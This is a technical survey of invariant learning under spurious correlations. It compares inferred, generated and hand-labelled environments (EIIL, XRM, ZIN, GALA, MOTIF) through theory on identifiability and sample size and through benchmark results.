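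Even a Z that identifies the environments perfectly may provide only weak evidence that a feature is spurious. In Colored MNIST, once colour is known, also knowing the environment lowers the uncertainty about the label only from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. A calculation from the exact probabilities shows that λ has to exceed about 24 before shape alone beats shape and colour together. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that recovery is impossible when the environments differ too little, even if they are known.

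A corollary applies to methods that infer environments from inputs and labels alone. The invariance-preserving condition fails if the partition can depend on the label, on the input and label together, or on each sample's index in the dataset. The environment can then reveal the label, which makes every feature look unstable. EIIL falls under the last case because it assigns samples freely. It need not fail on every run, however, because its frozen reference model restricts which split it finds. That restriction is the outside assumption, and it happens to suit Colored MNIST.

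#### Choosing the variable

A good Z is related to some of the spurious features, and is connected to the label only through the invariant features or not at all. It must be neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label. When the task is to diagnose disease from X-rays, the date of the scan may qualify, but the prescribed drug would not, because the prescription follows from the diagnosis.

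Checking the invariance-preserving condition directly would require knowing the invariant features, which the method is meant to find. ZIN therefore replaces an assumption about how networks learn with one about how the data were generated. This is usually an improvement, because a doctor, for example, can judge whether a prescription depends on a diagnosis but doesn't know which feature a ResNet will learn first.

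In a simulation where a spurious correlation weakened over time, ZIN had a worst-case accuracy of 85.4%, nearly matching the 85.5% of IRM, which was given the true environments. ERM had 57.3% and EIIL had 16.8%.

- **House prices.** With the year of construction as Z, the worst-case error was 0.482, compared with 0.670 for ERM. IRM reached only 0.682 with environments made by cutting the training period into five decades, so the learned partition was much better than the obvious manual one. Giving the year to EIIL as an extra input did not help (1.420).
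- **Smiling.** Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one facial attribute as Z, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with gender labels. One of the seven attributes is "high cheekbones", which annotators may tick more often for smiling faces. If so, it is partly an effect of the label and breaks the rule for choosing Z.
- **Land cover.** Location gave 66.1% and climate variables 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict the land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without any auxiliary variable, so location added little here.

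*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method meant to work without a separate Z. TIVA learns the partition from attributes that are independent of the label, and the paper proves that this works under certain conditions on the data. Those conditions have to supply what Z would have supplied. Independence from the label is not enough by itself, because an attribute can be independent of the label overall and still change how the label depends on the invariant features.

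*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) offers a partial check. It measures how much information its constructed environments share with each input feature, and whether the inputs account for the link between environment and label. All its environments passed by a wide margin. But the check covers the whole input, not just the invariant part, so it cannot show that the environments expose the invariant feature. Colored MNIST's original environments would fail the check, although IRM learns well from them. Red and green are equally common in both environments, as are the two shapes, so neither color nor shape alone carries any information about the environment.

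### GALA and the two-piece graphs

Auxiliary variables are often unavailable for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) examines what would make the problem solvable without these variables.

A basic example is a graph made by joining two pieces. One piece disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and the other with a probability β that varies between environments. In two equally sized environments, α could be 0.2 in both, while β is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. When the data are pooled, each piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time, so swapping the pieces' roles would not change the pooled distribution.

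Chen and colleagues propose two minimal assumptions. Variation sufficiency requires every spurious piece to change its relation to the label between at least two training environments, while the invariant piece keeps the same relation. Variation consistency requires that, in every environment, the spurious and invariant pieces differ in how strongly they are tied to the label. This second assumption excludes the 20–20 tie, and Chen and colleagues say that it also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

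The two assumptions are not enough by themselves to identify the invariant feature from pooled data. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both environments of Colored MNIST (80% and 90%, against 75% for shape) and of MCOLOR (85%, against 80% and 70% for shape). Both datasets satisfy both assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical.

So their method, GALA, has to get the separation from somewhere else. It trains an assistant model with ERM and splits the graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. A second network then learns to pick out the piece of each graph that is most similar across the two groups, comparing only graphs with the same label. The proof that this finds the invariant piece also assumes, as a third premise, that the spurious piece's relation to the label changes completely between the groups.

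An assistant trained on either digit dataset would follow colour. Shape then agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so GALA would keep shape. That is right for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR, where shape is spurious and the third premise is false. Chen and colleagues say this premise follows from variation sufficiency, but MCOLOR has sufficient variation and the assistant's errors still give the wrong groups. GALA thus depends on its assistant's errors just as EIIL depends on its reference model's errors.

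In experiments, GALA did well whichever piece was stronger. The table gives accuracy (%) on three-class versions of the two-piece graphs.

| Strength of the invariant piece | Strength of the spurious piece | ERM | GALA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.4 | 76.4 | 84.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.7 | 72.5 | 78.4 |

These are good results, but no two datasets in the table have the same two strengths with the roles exchanged, so the experiment does not test the case that the theorem rules out. On six datasets for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets, GALA improved on ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

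### Groupings proposed by a language model

Knowledge about the subject can also come from a language model. *MOTIF* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for layered perovskites, crystals in which organic molecules called spacers separate the inorganic layers. The task is to predict the band gap, which determines which light a material absorbs, for families of spacers absent from the training data.

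1. A language model sorts 313 spacers along nine chemical properties, such as size, polarity and flexibility. Each property divides the materials into two to four groups, which serve as candidate environments.
2. MOTIF discards any grouping in which one group holds more than 85% of the training samples.
3. For each remaining grouping, it tests whether each input feature has the same linear relation to the band gap in every group (a Chow test), and drops features that clearly do not.
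4. It trains a predictor on the surviving features and keeps the grouping only if this lowers the error on held-out groups of training data.
5. The final prediction is the median over the groupings it kept.

MOTIF does not use the language model to predict band gaps. The best method for prompting a language model to predict them had an average error of 0.461 electronvolts, compared with 0.122 for a standard predictor without a language model. MOTIF lowered the standard predictor's error to 0.111, with gains on four of the six spacer families and losses on two.

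In a stricter test, Jang and colleagues fixed the settings on two families and evaluated on the other four.

| Source of the groups | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| No groups | 0.1233 |
| Language model | 0.1174 |
| Chemical families defined by experts | 0.1190 |
| Clustering of the input features | 0.1222 |
| Hand-written chemical rules | 0.1244 |

Clustering, which uses no chemical knowledge, barely helped. This fits the theorem, but the differences are small, and the hand-written rules did slightly worse than using no groups. A classical feature-selection method that tests features on held-out environments reached 0.1169 without the language model, so the model's chemical knowledge was useful but not necessary.

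Filtering on the training data does not contradict the impossibility result, because it only selects among nine groupings that someone with chemical knowledge would find sensible, not among all possible splits. The selection is imperfect, since picking the best grouping for each family in hindsight would have lowered the error to 0.100 in the six-family test. Jang and colleagues say that spacers strongly influence the band gap. Some groupings may therefore reflect direct causes of the target, which would violate ZIN's conditions, and the check in step 4 would then be the only protection.

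### Whether generated environments escape the theorem

The theorem applies to algorithms that receive only P(X, Y). A person who recolours every digit at random adds the assumption that colour can change without changing the label. This is true on Colored MNIST, where a network trained on the recoloured digits learns shape. On MCOLOR, colour causes the label, so the same edit destroys the invariant feature and the network's test accuracy is 10%. The pooled data and the edit are identical in both cases, so the data cannot show whether the edit is correct, and that knowledge has to come from the person who chooses it.

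*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from the theory of recovering hidden causal variables. It shows that 30 existing results are special cases of one framework, in which the learner knows beforehand which observations share some property. The shared property need not come from a causal intervention. For example, someone who edits a photograph knows that the original and the edited copy show the same bird. The framework also requires that the property stop holding as soon as a representation includes anything outside the shared part. If every edit replaces the background but keeps the camera angle, the angle is shared too, and nothing trains the network to discard it.

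Automating the edit can bring the problem back. Some graph methods use the training data to estimate which piece of each graph is invariant and which is spurious, then create new graphs by recombining pieces from different samples. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method mistakes the spurious piece for the invariant one, recombining makes the invariant piece useless for prediction and leaves the spurious piece as predictive as before. Swapping shapes between Colored MNIST images would have the same effect. On two-piece graphs where the invariant piece had strength 0.8 and the spurious piece 0.6, one of these methods, GREA, scored 82.9%, above ERM's 77.3%. When the strengths were 0.7 and 0.9, GREA scored 39.0%, below ERM's 42.7%.

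A pretrained image generator or language model has an advantage because it was trained on other data and may have learned that birds can stand anywhere. The theorem does not rule out using such knowledge or guarantee that it is right for the dataset at hand.

Simulating an intervention also differs from performing one. Walking a cow into a desert and asking a bystander to name the animal tests whether the scenery affects the answer. An edited photograph usually keeps the original's label, which assumes that the scenery has no effect. Having people relabel some of the edited images would test this assumption. On recoloured MCOLOR digits, the new labels would mostly follow the new colours, making it obvious that keeping the original labels was a mistake.

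## How much the environments must differ

Recorded environments help only if the spurious features behave differently across them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify this difference in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* and work out how much data a learner needs at each level of it. In their analysis, a few very different environments help more than many similar ones.

### The separation parameter

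They use a linear model in which the input has d features, of which k are invariant and d − k are spurious. The label Y is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise. In environment e, spurious feature j is

X_j = μ_j(e) · Y + noise,

so μ_j(e) is the strength of its link to the label there. The separation parameter γ measures how much the spurious features shift between environments when the invariant features stay fixed at some value x:

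γ = √ E[ max_j ( max_e E_e[X_j | x] − min_e E_e[X_j | x] )² ].

The outer average is over x. If the invariant features are standardised and the weights have length 1, γ is the largest difference in any spurious feature's strength between two environments. For example, if the only spurious feature has strength 1.0 in one environment and 1.6 in another, γ is 0.6. Adding ten more environments with strengths between those two values would leave γ at 0.6.

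When the spurious correlation is equally strong in every environment, γ is 0 and all the environments have the same joint distribution. Every representation then passes the invariance condition, so the learner can't identify the right one, however much data it has. Knowing which environment each example came from gives it no advantage over pooling the data.

### The sample-size threshold

Above zero, Zhou, Li and colleagues find a critical number of samples per environment:

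n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²).

Here |E| is the number of environments, and k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify which k-dimensional part of the feature space is invariant. The constant C depends on the noise and the covariances of the features. If each environment has n > 2n* samples, some estimator estimates the invariant part with a mean squared error proportional to k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²). If n < n*/2, every estimator has a worst-case error above a fixed constant.

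With 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 17 environments, k(d − k) is 64, and the critical size n* is about 376C when γ is 0.1 but only 10.5C when γ is 0.6. Making the environments six times as different cuts the critical size 36-fold. Getting the same reduction at γ = 0.1 by adding environments would take 612 environments in total. It would also save no data overall, because the total across environments, n*|E| = C · k(d − k)/γ², doesn't depend on |E|.

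The theorem assumes that the estimation problem is well behaved near the right answer. It also requires every spurious direction to vary by an amount comparable to γ, which one large gap doesn't guarantee.

### Exposing every spurious direction

Suppose photographs have two spurious features, a background and a watermark, with these strengths.

| Environment | Background | Watermark | Background minus watermark |
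|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

With only the first two environments, γ is 0.6 and both features are visibly unstable. But the difference between the features has the same strength in both environments, so a learner can keep it as an invariant feature, and it will improve accuracy until the test data change. Adding the third environment reveals that this difference is also unstable.

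The general version of this argument uses the matrix

F = Σ_{e<e′} (μ(e) − μ(e′)) (μ(e) − μ(e′))ᵀ,

where μ(e) lists the strengths of all the spurious features in environment e. The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If it equals d − k, the invariant part is identifiable, barring exact numerical coincidences. Since |E| environments can differ in at most |E| − 1 independent directions, the condition needs at least d − k + 1 environments, which is why the example above had 17. *SplitJEPA* has a similar requirement for pairs of observations: no single pair has to reveal every direction of variation, but all the pairs together must.

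EIIL and XRM each infer two environments, so their splits can meet the rank condition only if there is a single spurious dimension. This is consistent with EIIL's failure on digits that have both a misleading colour and a misleading patch.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and part of the limit comes from how IRM uses environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar linear model for classification. With 16 spurious dimensions, IRM needs 17 environments, while one of the paper's algorithms, ISR-Cov, needs two. ISR-Cov compares the covariance of the inputs within one class across the two environments. The invariant part cancels, and the remaining difference covers all the spurious directions at once. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes an algorithm for which the number of environments needed grows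 only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions.

ISR-Cov works only if the variance of the spurious features within each class differs between the environments. Splitting the data by a model's errors may not produce this difference. For example, when EIIL splits Colored MNIST by whether colour agrees with the label, all images of the same class in an environment have the same colour, so the variance within each class is zero in both environments.

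### When the data suffice but the search is too slow

Even with enough data, an algorithm may not find the invariant features in a reasonable time. If only 4 of 1,000 features matter, an exhaustive search has about 41 billion sets to test.

Zhou, Li and colleagues construct a case where nothing much faster than exhaustive search would work. In their data, the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features among many, and a single added spurious feature varies in strength between environments. Exhaustive search can recover the invariant direction from a number of samples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Any fast algorithm that came close to that direction would also have found the hidden combination, which they assume no fast algorithm can do. The construction works with just two environments and a large γ, so greater diversity would not remove the difficulty.

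That assumption is unproven. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, which researchers widely believe to be hard. Zhou, Li and colleagues say that their assumption does not follow from existing results about planted cliques, and they show that one simple version of the hidden-combination problem is easy. Their result is also weak evidence about spurious correlations in particular. The hard part of their construction is finding anything that predicts the label apart from the one added feature, and someone who removed that feature and ran ordinary regression would face the same search.

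*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same, non-zero best linear predictor in two environments, even with the exact covariances, as if from unlimited data. No algorithm can answer this question quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Finding the best linear predictor in each environment is easy, so the difficulty here does come from invariance.

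Both results concern worst cases. If each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments, checking features one at a time can be enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues think Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are close to this easy case.

### Experiments that vary the diversity

The synthetic experiments used 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments, except when one of these numbers was varied. The score is the share of the algorithm's selected features that are truly invariant.

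| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing 4 of the 20 features at random would score 0.20, so at γ = 0.1 the algorithm did no better than chance. At γ = 0.6 it scored perfectly with 4 environments instead of 17, so the rank condition is stricter than necessary when each spurious feature has its own column.

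The results on images are harder to interpret. The table gives worst-group accuracy and a diversity measure that Zhou, Li and colleagues compute from a trained ERM network. For each feature in the network's last hidden layer, they compute its correlation with the label in each environment and take the range of those correlations. The measure is the median of these ranges.

| Dataset | Diversity | ERM | IRM | Measure on learned features |
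|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low (γ = 0) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Colored MNIST | High (γ = 0.8) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| CelebA | Low | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | High | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds | Low | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Waterbirds | High | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy rose by 23 points for IRM and by 22 for ERM, which doesn't use environments. When the two environments differ by 80 percentage points in how often colour contradicts the label (γ = 0.8), the average rate must lie between 40% and 60%. Colour then barely predicts the label in equally mixed data, so ERM benefits little from learning it. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant removing a bias that the environments shared, and ERM gained more than IRM. These experiments mostly show that less biased data improve accuracy.

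The measure on learned features rises with worst-group accuracy within each dataset. Zhou, Li and colleagues suggest computing it before trying invariant learning and, if it is low, looking for more varied environments instead of more samples. But the measure was 0.12 on Colored MNIST when γ was 0, so a small value is hard to distinguish from no diversity. The measure is also a median, so it can miss a shortcut that affects fewer than half of the features.

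*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence because it changes the gap between environments without changing the average bias. The researchers planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, for example by inserting a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text, depending on the label. In one series of tests, the shortcut agreed with the label 85% of the time on average, and the rates in the two environments were moved symmetrically away from that average, for example to 75% and 95%. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM. Small gaps already helped, and accuracy on reversed shortcuts tended to rise as the gap widened. Since the pooled data were equally biased throughout, the improvement must come from the difference between environments.

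The main experiments used agreement rates of 70% and 90% for two of the three types of shortcut. IRM beat ERM by 7 to 58 points on reversed shortcuts in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training set. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled biographies, in which gender predicts profession, so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed the correlation at test time, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM.

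The results were less encouraging for film reviews, where the shortcut was actors' names. A strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered its accuracy on the mixed test set from 73.9% to 70.4%. All these experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and a fully trained network might satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

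### The same samples, divided differently

Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, kept the samples fixed and changed only how they were divided into environments. They placed MNIST digits on photographs, with one background for each digit, and gave a few samples a different background at random. These exceptions made up about 1% of one environment and 2% of the other, and IRM did worse than ERM on this split. Then they moved all the exceptions, roughly 750 of 50,000 images, into one environment, so that the background always matched the digit in the other. IRM became much more accurate with the same images and labels.

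This regrouping required knowing which backgrounds were exceptions. To approximate it without that knowledge, Mishra and Liu run EIIL's inference step repeatedly, each time retraining the reference model on the larger environment from the previous round. That environment has fewer exceptions than the full dataset, so each new reference model should rely more on the background. After nine rounds, the smaller environment held a larger share of the exceptions, and IRM did better than with EIIL's single round. But just giving the two inferred environments equal weight worked about as well as IRM, so the benefit may come largely from giving the exceptions more weight.

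The ranking of the methods changed with 10% and 20% exceptions instead of 1% and 2%. ERM did best, and IRM with the original environments beat both EIIL and the repeated version. An ERM network trained on that many exceptions relies less on the background, which makes it a poor reference model.

### Which feature sets invariance can identify

Even with very different environments, more than one set of features can pass the invariance test. Suppose a house's size and location determine its price, and the year of construction affects the price only through the size. Size and location then have a stable relation to the price. So do size, location and year, because the year adds no information about the price once the size and location are known.

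Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes form the unique minimal invariant set, the one from which nothing can be removed. This assumes that no environment changes how the causes produce the label, and it needs two kinds of variation:

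- **In the effects.** If the tax rate is the same everywhere, the tax looks invariant too.
- **In the causes.** If houses have the same mix of locations everywhere, size alone can pass the test.

The model behind γ has no variation of the second kind, because its invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. It doesn't need this variation because it assumes the number of invariant features, k, is known. IRM's objective instead discourages dropping either cause, because it also rewards accuracy.

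In Patel's simulations with eight features, sets that added a harmless extra feature to the direct causes passed the test 92% to 100% of the time, as the theorem predicts. The test got every decision right at once less often, 38% of the time with 500 samples and 88% with 2,000. The theory requires every wrong set to violate invariance by some margin. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the difference between environments, much as it does with γ.

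Environments can also differ too much. If an intervention shifts the inputs so far that the environments barely overlap, a statistical test can wrongly detect a change in how the label depends on the inputs. In Patel's comparison, two natural tests wrongly rejected the direct causes in 49% and 100% of cases, although their intended error rate was 5%.

### Whether the theory covers inferred environments

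The discussion of γ assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution, and the same link to the label, in every environment. An algorithm that splits existing data may not preserve these properties. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) explain that the link is preserved if the data is split by a variable that the label does not influence, directly or indirectly, such as one fixed before the label was determined. They leave open how much such a split would reveal about the label's causes. ZIN's rules for choosing an auxiliary variable are based on similar reasoning.

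EIIL uses the label itself to divide the data, which can break the assumption even in the simplest version of the linear model. Let Y = X + noise and S = Y + noise, where X is invariant, S is spurious, and X and both noise terms have variance 1. Suppose the reference model relies entirely on S, which should be ideal for EIIL. With squared error, EIIL puts samples whose loss would fall if the prediction were scaled up in one environment, and samples whose loss would fall if it were scaled down in the other. This largely sorts the samples by how far their labels are from zero. When X is 1, the expected label is 1 in the pooled data, but about 1.41 in one inferred environment and 0.55 in the other. The invariant feature therefore looks unstable, and the formula for n* doesn't apply to this split.

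Regression experiments by Mishra and Liu suggest that this matters in practice. On eight synthetic problems, they measured how far each method's weights on the causal features were from the true weights. IRM with the true environments came closer than EIIL on seven of the eight.

In classification, splitting the data by errors is safe on Colored MNIST, but not when the inferred environments have different label odds. Chen and colleagues prove that when groups made from the spurious feature and the label differ in this way, no predictor can both satisfy the invariance condition and ignore the spurious feature. They also note that theory for recorded environments often assumes the spurious feature has a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, while an inferred group may contain only one value of that feature.

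A large measured difference between inferred environments is therefore weak evidence that the split is useful. On Colored MNIST, splitting examples by whether colour agrees with the label makes the gap for colour ten times as large as in the original environments, which would cut the critical sample size a hundredfold if the formula applied. Splitting by whether shape agrees with the label produces an equally large gap for shape, but this split is harmful.

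Generated environments fit the theory better. If the edits leave the birds intact, copies of a dataset that differ only in their backgrounds have the same invariant features, related to the label in the same way. The editor can also choose how much the copies differ and make enough of them to meet the rank condition for the known spurious features.

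## Inferred and generated environments compared with hand-labelled ones

Environments made without labels could improve on hand-labelled ones by giving higher accuracy under the shift that a benchmark tests, protecting against shifts that nobody has annotated, or costing less. Nearly all direct comparisons measure accuracy under a tested shift. On that measure, the best inferred environments roughly match hand-labelled ones, and do much better only where the hand labels don't suit the training method.

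### EIIL against recorded environments

On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues discarded each digit's environment label, ran EIIL on the pooled data, and then trained with IRM. In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) repeated the comparison with IRM and with a Bayesian variant that learns a distribution over the network's weights. The table gives test accuracy (%) with standard deviations across runs.

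| Learner | Recorded environments | EIIL's environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRM (Creager and colleagues) | 65.5 ± 2.3 | 68.4 ± 2.7 |
| IRM (Alesiani and colleagues) | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 68.0 ± 3.0 |
| Bayesian variant (Alesiani and colleagues) | 66.6 ± 2.7 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |

EIIL scored higher each time, but by 0.5 to 2.9 points, about as much as the results vary between runs. A better learner also closes the gap. Matymov and colleagues list accuracies of 69.8% and 70.5% for two later variants of IRM, presumably trained on the usual recorded environments.

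EIIL also needs a lot of data. Alesiani and colleagues trained on a single environment, in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. IRM alone had no second environment to compare and scored about 10%. With EIIL it reached 67.2% on 50,000 images, but only 42.9% on 10,000 and 12.7% on 1,000. The environment of exceptions would contain about 5,000 images in the largest case and 100 in the smallest, and a network can easily memorise 100 images. Training accuracy was 73.9% with 50,000 images, close to what shape alone allows, and 95.5% with 1,000, which is consistent with memorisation. The experiment has no matching figures for two recorded environments, so it doesn't show whether IRM would need fewer images with hand labels.

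On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% with EIIL's environments and 84.6% with the true groups, compared with 60.3% for ERM. EIIL's environments provided about three-quarters of the gain from hand labels. The shortfall is larger when measured against the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with the true groups after a wider search over settings.

On CivilComments, EIIL scored 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for GroupDRO, which used identity-group labels, and 61.6% for ERM. EIIL split the comments by its reference model's errors, but the selected reference model gave every comment the same answer, so the result provides little evidence about environment inference.

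### XRM against human annotations

Pezeshki and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained GroupDRO on seven datasets with three sources of groups: the class labels alone, human annotations, and XRM's environments. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over ten runs. ImageNetBG is a nine-class set of photographs meant to reveal whether a model relies on backgrounds.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human annotations | XRM |
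|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of these six | 70.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of all seven | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |

XRM beats human annotations by eight points overall, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, human annotations are ahead by about half a point. That is still a strong result for XRM, which closed nearly all of the ten-point gap between class labels and human annotations on those datasets.

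GroupDRO can't use the human environment labels on Colored MNIST, because colour helps to predict the class in both training environments. IRM can, and it scores 65% to 67% with them. GroupDRO also does better with different labels. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports 70.8% for GroupDRO on a version of Colored MNIST whose groups combine the class with the spurious attribute. The 60-point gap is therefore between XRM and one poor combination of environment labels and learner.

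IRM's figures should be adjusted downward, however, because Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose its settings. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned only on data in which colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time. When Liu, Hu and colleagues tuned IRM without test data for their experiments on kernelised HRM, it reached 46.8% on a smaller and slightly easier version of the dataset. XRM's 69.7% may therefore be a real improvement over what a practitioner would get from the recorded environments, though a much smaller one than the table suggests.

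The choice of learner also matters on the other datasets. Pezeshki and colleagues tried two simpler methods as well. Reweighting gives every group equal total weight, and subsampling discards samples until the groups are the same size. On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, reweighting averaged 78.3% with human annotations and 76.4% with XRM.

Subsampling did much worse with XRM's environments than with human annotations. Worst-group accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.7% on Waterbirds and from 71.1% to 44.6% on CivilComments. On MNLI the human annotations did worse, but their result varied by 26 points between runs. GroupDRO keeps adjusting the group weights during training, so it may better tolerate samples in the wrong group. Subsampling fixes the training set at the start, so it permanently discards useful data when the groups are wrong.

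### What human labels contribute through tuning

Human group labels can help in the training objective and in choosing settings. On the two text datasets, most of the benefit came from choosing settings. ERM never uses groups during training, but when Pezeshki and colleagues selected its settings by worst-group accuracy on human-labelled validation data, it scored 74.0% on CivilComments and 72.0% on MNLI. GroupDRO, with human annotations for both training and choosing settings, scored 73.8% and 73.4%. XRM with GroupDRO scored 72.2% and 72.1%, so it did no better overall than ERM with well-chosen settings.

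Among the image datasets, the same tuning raised ERM from 64.2% to 69.8% on MetaShift but added less than one percentage point on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds.

This makes the EIIL comparisons harder to interpret than the XRM ones. Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier researchers had found with limited access to suitable validation data, and they describe the results as an optimistic view of what invariant learning can do. On CivilComments they tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, so they compared having labels for training and validation with having them for validation alone. XRM also infers environments for the validation data, so Pezeshki and colleagues could use inferred groups for both training and validation, which is the comparison someone without labels needs.

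### Which benchmarks measure the right thing

Averaging over seven datasets makes sense only if all seven measure resistance to spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues found that such benchmarks often give conflicting results. In other researchers' published results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, another image benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

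They propose three requirements for a benchmark. ERM should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that are difficult for the same reason. To apply the last requirement, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ERM model) ].

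Here X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. The reweighted model is the same network trained with every sample weighted by the inverse of its group's size. K is high when discouraging the network from using the shortcut makes the correct labels in that group much more likely. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.15 for MNLI.

A simpler measure, the mutual information between label and attribute, would capture only part of this because it doesn't depend on the model. A network given only greyscale images can't use colour, however strongly colour predicts the label.

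ImageNetBG met none of the three requirements. ERM's accuracy on its groups had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, so it has no real worst group. MNLI failed the last requirement because, according to Bell and colleagues, researchers use it for a purpose its makers never intended. Both are among the seven datasets used to evaluate XRM. Removing them and Colored MNIST leaves only four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MetaShift), on which GroupDRO still averages nearly the same with XRM (81.7%) as with human annotations (82.2%).

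(Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary "gender" labels reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit them.)

To choose a method, they suggest computing K for one's own data and using the method that works best on the benchmark with the closest K. In five of eight trials, this beat the usual practice of picking the method with the best average performance. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from different regions of the world, it raised worst-group accuracy from 58.65% to 59.25%. Computing K requires group labels, so this approach is of limited use to someone who wants to infer environments.

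### New domains and the ERM baseline

Performing as well as hand-labelled environments is an achievement only where the hand labels improve results. According to Creager and colleagues, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that neither IRM nor other invariant learners consistently beat ERM when all the methods were tuned equally carefully. That study introduced DomainBed, a suite of image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches. A network trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the remaining one.

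Pezeshki and colleagues compared ERM on pooled data with CORAL, the covariance-matching method, on five of these datasets. They trained CORAL with either the recorded domains or XRM's environments. The table shows accuracy (%) on the unseen domain, averaged over the choice of unseen domain.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL, recorded domains | CORAL, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.97 | 77.87 | 77.66 |
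| PACS | 83.35 | 84.99 | 83.81 |
| OfficeHome | 65.47 | 67.74 | 67.01 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.02 | 48.51 | 49.60 |
| DomainNet | 31.69 | 41.97 | 35.87 |

On the first four datasets, the recorded domains improve on ERM by at most 2.3 points, so there is little gain for XRM to match. DomainNet is the only dataset where the recorded domains make a big difference, and XRM achieves only about 40% of that gain. DomainNet is also by far the largest, with 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains.

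XRM divides each class into two environments, regardless of how many domains the data contain. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude from DomainBed that two well-constructed environments can match a larger number of hand-labelled ones. The DomainNet result is evidence against this, although the number of environments may not be why XRM falls short there. DomainNet has 345 classes, so a network makes many mistakes that have nothing to do with whether an image is a painting or a sketch, and XRM can't separate those from the mistakes that do depend on the domain.

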